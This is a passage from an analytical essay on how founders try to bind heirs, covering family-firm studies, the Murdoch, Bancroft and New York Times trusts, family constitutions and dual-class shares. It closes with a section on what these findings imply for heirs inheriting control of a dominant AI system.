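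Founders can reduce misunderstandings by explaining their reasons while they are still around to answer questions, but they can do much less about an heir who fully understands them and disagrees.

### Who gets interviewed

Interviewers can talk only to families that still have a firm and are willing to discuss it. *The Old, the New, and the Used One* (Pauceanu, Zaharia and Benchis, 2025) is an extreme example. The researchers studied what legacy means in long-lived family firms that met the entry rules of the Henokiens, an association of very old family companies. The rules require a firm to be at least 150 to 200 years old and financially healthy, with the family still in ownership and a descendant of the founder in charge. The researchers contacted 22 firms and five replied. Representatives of those five firms described a legacy of knowledge, values, relationships and contributions to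 society.

Such selection can make families seem more faithful to the founder's values than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 families, 40 keep the founder's principles and 60 drop them. Half of the families that kept the principles still own the firm and agree to an interview, but only one in six of those that dropped them do. The researcher will interview 20 families that kept the principles and 10 that dropped them, and will conclude that two thirds of families keep them, when the real figure is 40 percent.

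The bias can also make changing the founder's values look better than it is. If those values were bad for business, heirs who kept them may have lost the firm, leaving those who revised them to be interviewed. This may partly explain the Austrian researchers' favorable view of change, because they interviewed no families that had lost their firms by refusing to adapt. Their sample also leaves out families that changed their values and then failed.

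How researchers ask also affects the answers. Pauceanu and colleagues asked each firm what it considered important to pass on to later generations for the business to succeed. An heir is unlikely to answer that the founder's values were irrelevant and the firm survived because it owned valuable land. Heirs also benefit from claiming continuity when they deal with employees, customers and cousins who own shares. In some companies, an heir who wants to look modern will instead exaggerate how much has changed since the founder's day. The Austrian researchers' questions about pride and conflict are less likely to prompt heirs to overstate either continuity or change. They also interviewed several members of each family, so one person's account is less likely to go unchallenged.

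### Words that outlast practices

Even a candid heir can be wrong about what the founder believed. After four generations, knowledge of the founder comes from family stories, old speeches and the memories of people who were children at the time, and each generation may have revised these accounts. Founders also change their minds, sometimes under their children's influence. If a founder adopts his daughter's concern for the environment at 65, an interviewer five years later will find that they agree closely and may wrongly conclude that he taught her.

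Heirs can use the founder's words to mean something different. Suppose a founder said "We look after our people" and meant that nobody would lose a job in a recession. His granddaughter says the same and means good training, flexible hours and a generous payment for those who have to leave. An interviewer would probably record the same value for both, but a 55-year-old machine operator would notice the difference. Heirs can also use different words for the same practice, as when the founder talked about thrift and the heir talks about sustainability, but both repair old machines instead of buying new ones.

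el Sehity advises families to preserve the "why" over the "what", and suggests, as an example, that a family foundation set up to fight substance addiction might extend its mission to digital dependency. Most founders would probably accept that extension. But the later the generation, the fewer people remain who can say what the "why" was, and the people who decide are usually those who want to make the change.

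Concrete dilemmas would be harder to answer with a slogan. Before a handover, a researcher could ask the founder and the heir separately whether they would spend €2 million to avoid layoffs, and whether they would sell to a competitor that planned to close the original factory. The researcher could ask the heir the same questions five years later, when the founder is no longer in charge, and compare the answers with what the firm did.

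The researcher would also need a comparison with strangers, as in the German study. If founders agreed with other families' heirs almost as often as with their own, most of the agreement would come from what business owners of the time have in common.

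## Trusts, family constitutions and super-voting shares: the record of binding heirs

A founder who doubts that the heirs will share a conviction can try to bind them by law. In a trust, trustees hold the family's shares for the heirs under terms the founder set. A family constitution is a written agreement, signed by the relatives, on matters such as who may work in the firm. A founder can also leave the heirs super-voting shares. In *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?*, Villalonga and Amit (2009) found that families behind large US companies often held their shares through trusts, but that votes beyond their equity stake came from super-voting shares and voting pacts, and rarely from the trusts.

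Consultants who help families with succession often warn that only 30 percent of family firms reach the second generation and 13 percent the third.

### Where the 13 percent comes from

John Ward, a family business scholar, published the figures in 1987. According to Family Business Magazine's *A critical look at 'survival' statistics*, his team followed 200 randomly selected Illinois manufacturers through annual listings from 1924 to 1984. By the end, 40 of them (20 percent) still existed as independent companies under the same name. The 13 percent refers to the 26 firms that the same families still owned.

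The Family Business Consulting Group, which Ward co-founded, points out that 30 percent of the firms made it *through* the second generation, not *to* it, as is popularly claimed. Ward (2011), in *The Challenge of Keeping a Family Firm Alive*, likewise wrote that 13 percent last "through the third generation". A firm that gets through three generations of 20 years has lasted 60 years, while one that only reaches the third may have lasted 40.

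Thirteen percent over 60 years is also less alarming when expressed as a rate per generation. If firms left family ownership at a steady rate, about 3.3 percent of the remaining firms would leave each year. About 51 percent would remain after 20 years, 26 percent after 40 and 13 percent after 60, so a family would have roughly even odds of keeping the firm for another generation. Whether that is bad depends on how other manufacturers did over the same years, which included the Great Depression and a world war.

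The count also treats every exit as a failure. The Family Business Consulting Group objects that some of the missing families had sold to a competitor at a good price or carefully wound up a business in a dying industry. A family that sold for a fortune and started another company counts the same as one that went bankrupt, while a family that kept the firm but abandoned all the founder's values counts as a survivor. Because the statistic measures only ownership, a founder who cares about what the firm does needs other evidence.

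### The Murdochs

Rupert Murdoch built two media companies, Fox Corporation and News Corp, from an Australian newspaper business he inherited from his father. A family trust dating from his 1999 divorce held about 40 percent of the votes in each. After his death, his four eldest children would have had equal say over those votes, so Prudence, Elisabeth and James could have outvoted Lachlan, who chaired both companies. Lachlan broadly shares his father's conservative views, while DW describes James and Elisabeth as more centrist.

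The trust was irrevocable, so Murdoch could change it only with the beneficiaries' permission or a court order (Fortune, 2024). Three of the four beneficiaries refused. He asked a Nevada probate court to let him give Lachlan permanent and exclusive control, because he feared that disagreement among the children would affect the companies' direction. In the summer of 2024, the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, ruled that Murdoch could amend the trust if he showed that he was acting in good faith and for the sole benefit of his heirs.

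That test required Murdoch to defend a wish about editorial policy on financial grounds. *Probate commissioner rejects Rupert Murdoch's attempt to change family trust* (2024), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, described one aim of the change as keeping Fox News conservative. According to Fortune (2024), Murdoch argued in court that Lachlan's control would serve the financial interests of all the children. The two aims are compatible if Fox is worth more as a conservative channel, since the siblings would then profit from being outvoted. But Gorman did not believe that the purpose was to benefit all the children. In December 2024 he found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in "bad faith" and called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent.

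Murdoch planned to appeal, but in September 2025 the family settled. The three siblings gave up their interest in both companies for a reported $3.3 billion, or $1.1 billion each. They agreed not to buy shares in either company again, according to Axios' *Murdoch family resolves messy succession battle with new family trust* (2025). A new trust runs until 2050, and Lachlan alone controls its votes. Murdoch's two youngest daughters, Grace and Chloe, are equal financial beneficiaries but have no say, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

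To help pay for this, the old trust sold about 31 million voting shares to the public. The family's holding company was left with about 36.2 percent of the votes at Fox and 33.1 percent at News Corp, according to Fortune (2025). Lachlan therefore has sole control of a smaller block of votes, and the other shareholders could outvote him if they united.

The old trust gave four heirs equal votes, and Rupert Murdoch, who had set it up, could not undo that. The new one fixes who votes until Lachlan is nearly 80 but leaves Fox's politics to him. His father's only protection against a later change in Lachlan's views is having chosen the child who already agreed with him.

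Outsiders know less about this case than the coverage suggests, because the Nevada court sealed nearly all the documents. The quotations from the 2024 ruling come from a copy the *New York Times* obtained. In December 2025 the state's supreme court found that the lower court had misread the law as requiring it to seal the records, according to Wilson Elser's *Nevada Supreme Court Rules Sealing in Murdoch Family Trust Dispute Improper* (2026).

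### The Bancrofts and Dow Jones

News Corp owns the *Wall Street Journal* because another family chose to give up control of the paper's publisher, Dow Jones. Clarence Barron bought Dow Jones in 1902, and his stepdaughter's descendants, the Bancrofts, controlled it for most of the following century. By 2007 they owned about a quarter of the equity but had about 64 percent of the votes, because their shares, many of them held in trusts, carried ten votes each. Several relatives sat on the board, but none ran the company.

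That spring Murdoch offered $60 a share, or about $5 billion, when the shares had been trading at about $36. Members of the controlling family with just over half of all the votes said no. By the end of July, enough of them had changed their minds for the sale to proceed, and one family director had resigned in protest. The sale closed in December.

The number of relatives helps explain the change. The offer added roughly $500 million to the value of the family's stake. Split equally among about three dozen adults, that would be about $14 million each, and most of them had no role at the newspaper to give up. The cousins who shared an olive oil mill faced the same calculation with smaller sums.

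The super-voting shares prevented anyone from buying Dow Jones without the family's consent, but they left each branch of the family and its trustees to decide whether to give it. Trustees normally have to look after the beneficiaries' financial interests, and it is hard to argue that refusing an offer two thirds above the market price serves those interests.

The Bancrofts tried to bind the buyer by making News Corp accept, as a condition of the sale, a five-member committee with a say over the appointment and removal of the top editors. The family had no votes once the sale closed, so it had no vote with which to object when the *Journal*'s managing editor resigned about four months later, in April 2008. The committee learned of the resignation only after he had agreed to go.

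The Bancrofts would be a family that failed to survive in Ward's count, but they did extremely well as investors. Newspaper values collapsed soon after they sold Dow Jones to News Corp, and by early 2009 News Corp had written down the value of Dow Jones by $2.8 billion.

### The Ochs-Sulzbergers and the *New York Times*

Adolph Ochs bought the *New York Times* in 1896, and his descendants still control it. The company has two classes of shares. The public owns nearly all of the first class, which elects about 30 percent of the directors. A family trust holds most of the second, which elects the rest.

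The company's proxy statements, which shareholders receive before they vote, describe the trust's primary objective as keeping the *Times* an independent newspaper, "entirely fearless, free of ulterior influence and unselfishly devoted to the public welfare". An ordinary trust has no stated purpose beyond its beneficiaries' wealth. The trustees must keep the shares and vote against any sale of the company unless they conclude that a sale would serve the trust's objective better. A trustee who turned down $60 for a $36 share could therefore cite the deed to justify the refusal.

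The family has kept control despite having reasons to sell. In 2007 holders of about 42 percent of the public shares withheld their votes from the company's directors, in a protest led by a Morgan Stanley fund manager who objected to the two classes of shares. In 2009 the company borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim and stopped paying dividends, which cost the relatives income. In 2018 A. G. Sulzberger, Ochs's great-great-grandson, became publisher, while professional CEOs ran the business.

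The *Times* trust calls for independence, a broad principle, and leaves each publisher to decide what a fearless newspaper would print. Ochs could bind his descendants more easily than Murdoch could bind his because he asked less of them. An heir could move the *Times* to the left or the right without breaking the trust's terms, whereas a trust meant to keep a channel conservative would need someone to decide what counts as conservative in 2045.

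Showing that a trust with a purpose usually works, or that scattered cousins usually sell, would take many more cases than these three. They became famous because the newspapers and the fights were large, and all three families owned companies that bring political influence, a private benefit of control that few manufacturers offer. The Bancrofts and the Ochs-Sulzbergers also differed in several ways. The Ochs-Sulzbergers had a relative in charge of their newspaper and the Bancrofts did not, and no bidder publicly offered the *Times* family a premium comparable to the one the Bancrofts were offered.

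### Relatives who cannot leave

*The impact of ownership transferability on family firm governance and performance* (Fan and Leung, 2020) compares 72 Hong Kong-listed firms that families controlled through trusts with 144 whose families held the shares directly, using data from 1990 to 2008.

They argue that a trust removes the usual way of ending a family quarrel. A sister who owns her shares can sell them to her brother, which gives her money and gives him a larger stake and more reason to work hard. If a trust holds the shares, she can't sell them. Suppose a trust owns 60 percent of a firm for three siblings, so that each is entitled to 20 percent of the profits. One of them runs the firm and could add $1 million to its profits by working much harder, but he would want at least $300,000 for the extra work. His share of the gain is $200,000, so he doesn't do it. If he could buy out one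 sister, his share would be $400,000 and he would. When nine cousins have replaced the three siblings, each cousin's share of the same gain is less than $70,000.

Fan and Leung estimated how likely a family was to quarrel from features such as the age gap between the founder's first and last sons, reasoning that children born far apart have less in common. Where conflict was more likely, trust-controlled firms tended to pay higher dividends, invest less for the long term and perform worse. The pattern was stronger where the trust was older or held more of the shares.

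One of their cases is Sun Hung Kai Properties, a leading Hong Kong developer. Before he died in 1990, its founder, Kwok Tak-seng, put the controlling stake into a Jersey trust with a 100-year rule for his wife and three sons. The sons were to run the company together, but they fell out. In *When family trusts affect the value of firms* (Perspectives@SMU, 2019), a summary of the research, Fan describes a similar fight at another developer, Great Eagle, and says that locking up the family's stakes prolonged such infighting.

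The quarrels themselves would presumably hurt firms with direct ownership too, so comparing the two groups partly isolates the effect of the trust. It does so only partly because a founder who expects a bitter fight may choose a trust for that reason. Founders also had a tax reason to use trusts until Hong Kong abolished inheritance tax in 2006, which makes it less likely that only worried founders chose them. Fan and Leung could not see the trust deeds, so they couldn't tell whether clauses for settling disputes made a difference.

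*Family Firm Performance* (Scholes, Elliott and colleagues, 2015), an unpublished conference paper on 200 family firms in the UK, also linked trusts to significantly lower growth and profitability.

Because the Murdoch trust gave heirs no way to leave, the three siblings could get out only after a lawsuit and a settlement that required the family to dissolve the trust. But preventing heirs from leaving may be a founder's whole reason for creating a trust. If the Bancrofts' trustees had been unable to sell, the *Journal* would have stayed in the family, and any relatives who wanted to leave would have had to stay too.

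### Constitutions that relatives sign

A family constitution relies more on agreement than on force. Spain has the best evidence on whether it helps, because several regional governments paid 30 to 50 percent of the cost of drafting one and kept lists of the firms that applied. Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo (*Family Constitution and Business Performance*, 2017) identified 265 family firms that adopted one between 2003 and 2013. They paired each with a family firm that had none, from the same region and industry and of similar size, age, debt and profitability. The median firm had about ten employees.

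The typical constitution is about 40 pages long and has five signatures. It opens with the firm's history, principles and values. The rest is mostly rules, such as what training relatives need before they join the firm, who may buy shares and at what price, and how a family council works. In-laws usually don't sign, and the rules generally bar them from owning shares or working in the firm. Consultants told the researchers that most constitutions come from second-generation firms. The documents therefore often record the founder's values as the children remember them. They are also often written shortly before the third generation, when families in the Austrian interviews were most likely to rethink those values.

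Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo report that firms with a constitution improved their return on assets more over the next two years. The gain was larger at firms with a professional CEO, several family owners or a later generation in control, where there are more people whose interests can clash. The returns themselves look much less impressive. (They are earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, as a percentage of assets.)

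| | Median, with constitution | Median, without | Mean, with constitution | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.89 | 4.91 |
| One year later | 1.74 | 1.71 | 2.59 | 1.56 |
| Two years later | 1.26 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The medians with and without a constitution are almost identical throughout, and after two years the mean is lower with one. Yet the main estimate implies that a constitution raised the growth in returns by about 75 percent of the starting level, or 2.3 percentage points for a firm at the median.

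The likely reason is that the researchers measured growth as a percentage of the initial return, which exaggerates changes when that return is small. A firm whose return rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent records growth of 400 percent, while one that goes from 10 to 12 percent records 20 percent. Their formula also gives growth of 100 percent for a firm whose losses deepen from 2 to 4 percent of assets, because it divides one negative number by another.

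Return on equity gives the constitutions somewhat better support. In the year of adoption, the median was 7.3 percent for firms with a constitution and 5.5 percent for firms without one. Two years later, it was 7.4 and 3.5 percent. From the third year on, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Firms with a constitution also had slightly more debt in those first two years, which can raise return on equity without any improvement in the business.

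Selection is also a problem. The consultants said that families in serious conflict generally never finish the document, so the families that sign a constitution may simply be the ones that get along. The researchers excluded firms that belonged to a regional family business association from the comparison group, which may have left it with less ambitious or less well-advised families.

The study measured profits, so it cannot show whether heirs kept to the principles in their family constitutions. A court can enforce a rule about selling shares if the relatives have put it into a binding contract, but it can do very little to enforce a paragraph about honesty and hard work.

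### Votes with and without an expiry date

Super-voting shares bind the other shareholders more than they bind the heirs. In the United States a founder has to create them before the company lists, because since 1994 the stock exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the share of newly listed US companies with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. When the rocket company SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk held about 42 percent of the equity and more than 80 percent of the votes.

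A company's charter can set a date, called a sunset, when super-voting shares lose their extra votes and every share has one vote. Without a sunset, the extra votes can remain in force after the founder dies. In 2018 Robert Jackson attacked what he called "corporate royalty" in his first public speech as a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He argued that investors who buy shares with permanently inferior voting rights have to trust the founder's children and grandchildren as well as the founder.

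Jackson and his staff studied 157 companies that had listed with two classes of shares over the previous 15 years. The two-class structure had an expiry date at 71 of them and none at the other 86. Seven or more years after listing, the companies without an expiry date traded at a significant discount to those with one, according to IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018). The few companies that later gave up their second class of shares rose significantly in value when they did.

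Jackson called the analysis preliminary, and the groups were small. Only companies that had listed by about 2011 could have been public for seven years, so the key comparison must cover fewer than 157 firms. Founders also chose whether to accept an expiry date. Those who did may have been more confident in their business, or had investors strong enough to insist on other protections too.

Adams and Ferreira review larger studies that find a similar change with age. Cremers and colleagues (2024) matched 563 companies with two classes of shares (dual-class companies) to similar companies with one. In the year of listing, the dual-class companies' market-to-book ratio was about 14 percent higher. The advantage lasted about six years and then turned into a discount. Kim and Michaely (2019) followed 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. When an older company merged its two classes into one,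 its share price rose by about 4.4 percent, while young companies' share prices did not change.

The closest thing to an experiment came in 1934, when Belgium's parliament abolished unequal voting shares. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that shareholders gained at companies that had introduced such shares late in their history and lost slightly at companies that had them from the beginning. Other news may have moved prices at the same time, but the results again fit the pattern that unequal votes suit a company's early years best.

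These results are weaker evidence about heirs than Jackson implied in his speech. A founder who lists a company at 45 is 52 when the discount appears, and the children may still be at school. The studies mostly record investors losing patience with living founders, or with companies that have stopped growing. In Cremers and colleagues' data, the early premium came entirely from companies with a founder younger than 49 in a top job. That gives some reason to expect less of a successor, but it does not measure how successors perform.

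What triggers the expiry of super-voting rights matters more to an heir than whether the charter has an expiry provision. Kim and Michaely found that two thirds of the companies had one, but that most provisions took effect only if the controller transferred shares or let the holding fall below a threshold. A controller can avoid both triggers, and if the charter also exempts gifts to relatives, the founder's daughter inherits every vote. An expiry at the founder's death would leave the founder's control intact for life but prevent the heir from inheriting it.

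### The founders' case and the critics'

Founders say they need lasting control because outside shareholders will not wait for a long project to pay off. Jackson accepted this as a reason for temporary control. Founders can also argue that super-voting shares let a family take more risks with the business. Bauguess and colleagues (2012), whose study Adams and Ferreira also cover, examined 142 established US companies, many of them family-controlled, that created a second class of shares between 1978 and 1998. Companies whose insiders then sold a meaningful part of their equity invested more and became more profitable relative to their industries. Bauguess and colleagues suggest that insiders became less cautious once less of their wealth was in one firm.

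Super-voting shares do not clearly protect bad managers either. Aran and colleagues (2025) matched 79 companies that had two classes of shares with similar companies that had one, and found that boards replaced about 7 percent of CEOs a year in both groups. But 32 percent of the companies with one class were taken over, compared with 16 percent of those with two. The lower takeover rate serves a founder who wants the firm to stay independent. However, these were recently listed companies backed by venture capital, and a board may find it easier to remove a founder who has failed than an heir whose parent controls the votes.

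On fairness, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge replied to Jackson in *Perpetual Dual Class Stock versus the SEC's Dubious Raised Eyebrow Power* (2018) that people who buy shares with inferior votes pay less for them. If they also know that the founder's grandson may one day run the company, they have not been cheated. In support of Bainbridge's point, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that holders of such shares in family-controlled companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in nonfamily companies with one class of shares.

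The critics' better argument is that a low share price compensates shareholders for an heir's poor management but doesn't compensate workers or customers. Jackson's objection was also partly moral. "In America, we don't inherit power," he said, and data on returns can't settle whether that principle should apply to companies. Founders can answer that a ban would do harm too. Adams and Ferreira note that founders who can't keep their votes may sell fewer shares to the public, which would leave ordinary investors out of the companies that Jackson wanted them to be able to own.

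Ending the extra votes at the founder's death would answer much of the critics' objection while preserving most of the founders' case, because the argument that vision justifies extra votes is strongest for the founder. It would also rule out the arrangement at the *New York Times*. Ochs died in 1935, and under such a rule, anyone who then bought a majority of the shares could have decided the newspaper's purpose.

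## How far the findings carry over to inherited control of a powerful AI system

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, were negotiating over a for-profit arm that could raise more money than the nonprofit they had started two years earlier. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted to control it. Sam Altman, another founder and now the chief executive, told a federal court in Oakland, California, on May 12, 2026 that their co-founders had asked Musk who would get that control if he died. Altman testified that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, and then something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". The idea made Altman uneasy, he said, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

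OpenAI's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people. According to Fortune (2026), Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

OpenAI had published a similar account, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), four months before Altman testified. The company wrote that when the founders discussed succession, Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI". This is not independent confirmation, since Musk was suing both OpenAI and Altman. The tone also differs, because Altman's version has Musk thinking aloud about who might inherit a company, while OpenAI's has him talking about his children controlling AGI. In either version, a remark that Altman recalled almost nine years later is not evidence that Musk had a plan.

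Altman also testified that Musk at first wanted 90 percent of the equity and never asked for less than a majority, as Hairsine (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. According to Altman, Musk told the others that he needed control only in the early days, but wouldn't put that in a contract. Such a contract would have worked much like an expiry date on super-voting shares and left his children less control to inherit.

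Musk, by contrast, presented himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he too has said he didn't want any one person to control AGI. His lawyer attacked Altman's honesty, citing former colleagues who had called Altman deceptive.

On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, DW reported. The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the trial did not settle whose account was right. Musk's claims also concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, not his plans for his children. He called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, in a post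 quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Musk never got control of OpenAI, but he later founded another AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He holds more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, so anyone who inherits his shares with their extra voting power intact will control an AI developer.

### What an heir might inherit

The heir to an AI company with strong rivals would be in much the same position as the heir to any other large listed firm. Customers could switch, engineers could leave, and the share price would reflect what investors thought. The findings are harder to apply to an heir who controls a dominant system, meaning one that is far more capable than any rival, does most of the work a company now needs people to do, and obeys whoever controls the shareholder vote. Nobody has inherited such a system, so any claim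 about how heirs would use one is an inference. A finding about family firms applies to these heirs only if whatever caused it is also present in their case.

The size of the effects almost certainly doesn't carry over. The Norwegian firms had about ten employees on average, and many of the Danish ones were small too. Courts in both countries enforce contracts and protect minority shareholders. Even the heirs at large US companies had boards, auditors and competitors. A fall of two percentage points in a firm's operating return measures a loss to its owners, and can't be used to estimate how much harm an heir could do with a system on which whole industries or an army depended. That harm might not reduce profits at all, since an heir could grow richer by misusing a dominant AI.

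### Skill and judgment

Heirs tend to be less able than the best outsider because a family has few candidates and exceptional parents usually have less exceptional children. AI wouldn't change either fact, but it could make an heir's ability matter less. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel expect this to happen in investing. They argue that once AIs choose the investments, everyone who spends the same on advice will get equally good advice, and individual genius will stop mattering.

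Tom Davidson makes a similar point about rulers in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025). He argues that people are more likely than advanced AI systems to make enormous blunders, for example in handling threats, but that a person who followed AI advice could do as well as the AI.

But heirs at listed US companies could already hire expensive consultants, and their operating returns still fell about two points behind those of professional managers. Kustec and colleagues think Norway's inside heirs did worse because they had absorbed their parents' fixed ideas, and better advice won't help an heir who ignores it.

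Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI's advice is right 95 percent of the time. An heir who always follows it makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions. A second heir, who can't tell when the advice is wrong, overrules it in 20 of the 100 and decides 12 of those 20 correctly. That heir makes 12 mistakes, 4 by following bad advice and 8 by overruling the system. If the advice improves until it is right 99 percent of the time, the first heir makes 1 mistake and the second still makes about 9. Better AI would therefore close the gap in ability only for heirs who know when to follow its advice.

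An heir who always followed the system's advice would have a different problem, because accurate predictions don't determine what the system should be used for. An AI might correctly predict that ending a cheap service for hospitals would add $3 billion to profits, but the heir would still have to decide whether to end it. In an ordinary firm, long-serving managers who share the founder's priorities can influence such decisions even if the heir doesn't share them. If AI takes over those managers' work and gets its priorities from the heir, that influence disappears.

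The heir could also let the AI run the company. In Burkart and colleagues' model, a family hesitates to hire a better manager because the manager may divert the firm's money. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would divert nothing. In the model's worked example, the firm brought in 100 under a professional, and the founder kept at most 90 after paying and monitoring the professional. If an AI also brought in 100 and cost 5 to run, the family would keep 95. It might also keep some of the pleasure of being in charge, which was worth 10 in the example.

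An obedient AI that could run the firm well would remove one of the main reasons for a family to give up control, which is that none of its members can do so. Burkart and colleagues did not consider AI, and this inference depends on the AI's obedience. If the system pursued its own aims, the family would again have to monitor a manager, and this one would be much more capable than they are.

Founders might also find it harder to judge their heirs. For many US heirs, college admission was one of the few times strangers had assessed them. If future heirs study and work with AI, their grades and early careers will be weaker evidence of their own judgment. A founder would need to test more directly whether an heir can tell good advice from bad, perhaps by giving the heir both.

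### The checks on a poor heir

An heir who runs an ordinary firm badly eventually loses other people's cooperation. The table lists the checks that stop such an heir and what would have to be true of an AI system for each check to fail.

| Check | Why it works in a firm | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They can buy from a competitor | No competitor has a comparable system |
| Lenders and investors | The firm needs their money | The system earns enough to pay for its own growth |
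| Staff | The firm can't run without them, and they can quit | The system does their work |
| Bankruptcy | Losses put someone else in charge of the assets | Income is too large for bad decisions to exhaust |

Bankruptcy is hard on workers, but it stops the heir from making more mistakes with the firm. The Danish data contain weak evidence that firms run by relatives fail more often when they were less profitable to begin with. If the same heir controlled a dominant AI, bankruptcy might never remove them, and they could go on making mistakes for 40 years.

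Heirs have also limited their own power by wasting their inheritance. The New Republic's *In Praise of the Idle Rich Wastrel* argues that if taxes can't stop families from accumulating wealth across generations, the remaining hope is heirs who squander it. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, spending sprees will be the only limit on how long a family fortune lasts and how large it grows relative to others. They also expect families to invest in "commitment technology", such as complex trusts, to stop heirs from spending too fast. In Forethought's March 2026 podcast *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell argues that family dynasties and inheritance will become far more important after automation.

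Both are about wealth, which is not quite the same as control of an AI system. But the reasoning seems to extend to the idle heir who worried Carnegie. In an ordinary firm, an heir who doesn't want to work has to appoint someone else or watch the business decline. With an AI to do the work, an idle heir can keep control indefinitely. *Dos Capital*, a critical reply to Trammell and Patel, objects that economic arguments about AI often rest on assumptions that are unstated and sometimes false. The idle heir's continued control, for example, depends on the law still protecting an heir's property when it is this powerful.

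A government could tax the heir heavily or take the AI system away. Trammell and Patel favor taxing large inheritances, and think redistribution could become easier in some ways because nobody would need to reward hard work. They also acknowledge the old worry that the rich will shape policy in their own favor, and they note that a ruling elite with an obedient robotic military could put down a revolt without popular support. The state's ability to check the heir may therefore depend on whose system is stronger.

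Disagreement within the family could still restrain an heir after automation, because it doesn't depend on the firm needing customers or staff. Musk's reported answer was "my children", and if several siblings inherited equal votes, a reckless one would need support from the others. Lachlan Murdoch would have needed his siblings' support under his family's old trust. But a founder can remove this check by leaving every vote to one child. Relatives may also be harder to buy out than the Bancrofts were. A Bancroft cousin with no job at the *Wall Street Journal* had good reason to sell a share of it for about $14 million, but a share in a dominant AI might provide anything the money could buy.

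### Promises to people the heir no longer needs

Heirs keep implicit contracts partly because they will need workers in the future. In the invented no-layoffs example, an heir who broke the promise would save €10,000 per worker in the slump but pay €12,000 more in wages over the next four good years.

That calculation assumes that the firm will need just as many workers after the slump. If AI lets it manage with a fifth fewer, the cost of breaking the promise falls to €9,600 for each current worker, and the heir gains by breaking it. An heir who expected eight more good years would still keep it unless the firm needed less than about 42 percent of its workers. But if the firm will need no workers, even an heir who stays for life gains by breaking the promise.

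The computer scientist David Duvenaud applies similar reasoning to whole countries. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2025, Duvenaud argues that once AI can do everything people do for less money, citizens will become a liability to the state instead of an asset. They could still campaign for a larger share of what AI produces, which might put governments that tried to preserve civil liberties at a disadvantage against those that restricted them. Duvenaud was talking about governments, so it is an inference that an heir would come to see employees or customers the same way.

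Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic. They point out that power can come from the ability to do damage as well as from being useful, and that many people may still have that ability after their labor has lost its value. They think a society could, with some imagination, use this to give everyone a say in how it writes its laws. That might protect people as citizens, but it would do less for a foreman whose pension depends on the goodwill of the founder's granddaughter.

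An heir who keeps promises out of conviction would have no reason to stop once they no longer needed anyone. The French studies can't show how common such heirs are, because in the firms they covered, the loyal choice was usually also the profitable one. An heir's motive would be clearest once they no longer needed anyone, but if that motive turned out to be profit, the people who had relied on the promises would be harmed.

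### Five heirs in a row

Succession studies mostly report averages, which suit an investor with shares in hundreds of family firms. Suppose that nine heirs in ten raise their firm's operating return by 2 points and the tenth lowers it by 8. Heirs then add 1 point on average, and a researcher would correctly report that they do well. Someone who depends on a single firm for a job, a pension and a place to live would care much more about the tenth heir.

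If one dynasty controlled a dominant AI, everyone would be in that person's position, and the risk would return with each handover. Suppose each heir had a 10 percent chance of being disastrous, regardless of how the others turned out. The chance that the first five heirs were all acceptable would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, leaving a 41 percent chance of at least one disastrous heir. The 10 percent is invented, and research on family firms cannot supply a real figure. At 2 percent per heir, the chance of at least one disastrous heir in five would be about 10 percent.

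Relatives resemble each other, so their risks are probably not independent. In the extreme case, a family's way of raising children might make all of its heirs disastrous or none of them. The chance of at least one disastrous heir would then be only 10 percent, but if one heir was disastrous, all five would be.

It matters more whether anyone can stop a bad heir in time. If others removed nine out of ten disastrous heirs before they did lasting damage, the risk per heir would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the risk over five heirs from 41 percent to about 5 percent. Choosing heirs more carefully would have to cut the share of disastrous ones by nine tenths to reduce the risk as much. A board can usually dismiss a disastrous professional CEO, but it has less power over an heir who holds most of the votes and can dismiss the board.

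### Whether drift is a danger or a safeguard

In the model of how values fade, each generation's values move part of the way from the founder's toward everyone else's. This drift is good if the founder's values were worse than most people's and bad if they were better, so people's opinions of it depend largely on which kind of founder they have in mind.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2005 that for totalitarian states "succession is the key to longevity", and that the great technological danger is anything that helps them solve the problem of succession. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended because either foreign armies defeated them or new leaders made them less totalitarian. A reader's summary of his view in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* gives the example of the Soviet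 Union, where the rulers after Stalin lost their nerve, in a process that ended with Gorbachev.

On this view, drift eventually rescues people from a bad founder. But Stalin's successors were party officials rather than his children, so they are evidence about successors in general, not heirs. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, and the regime is still totalitarian.

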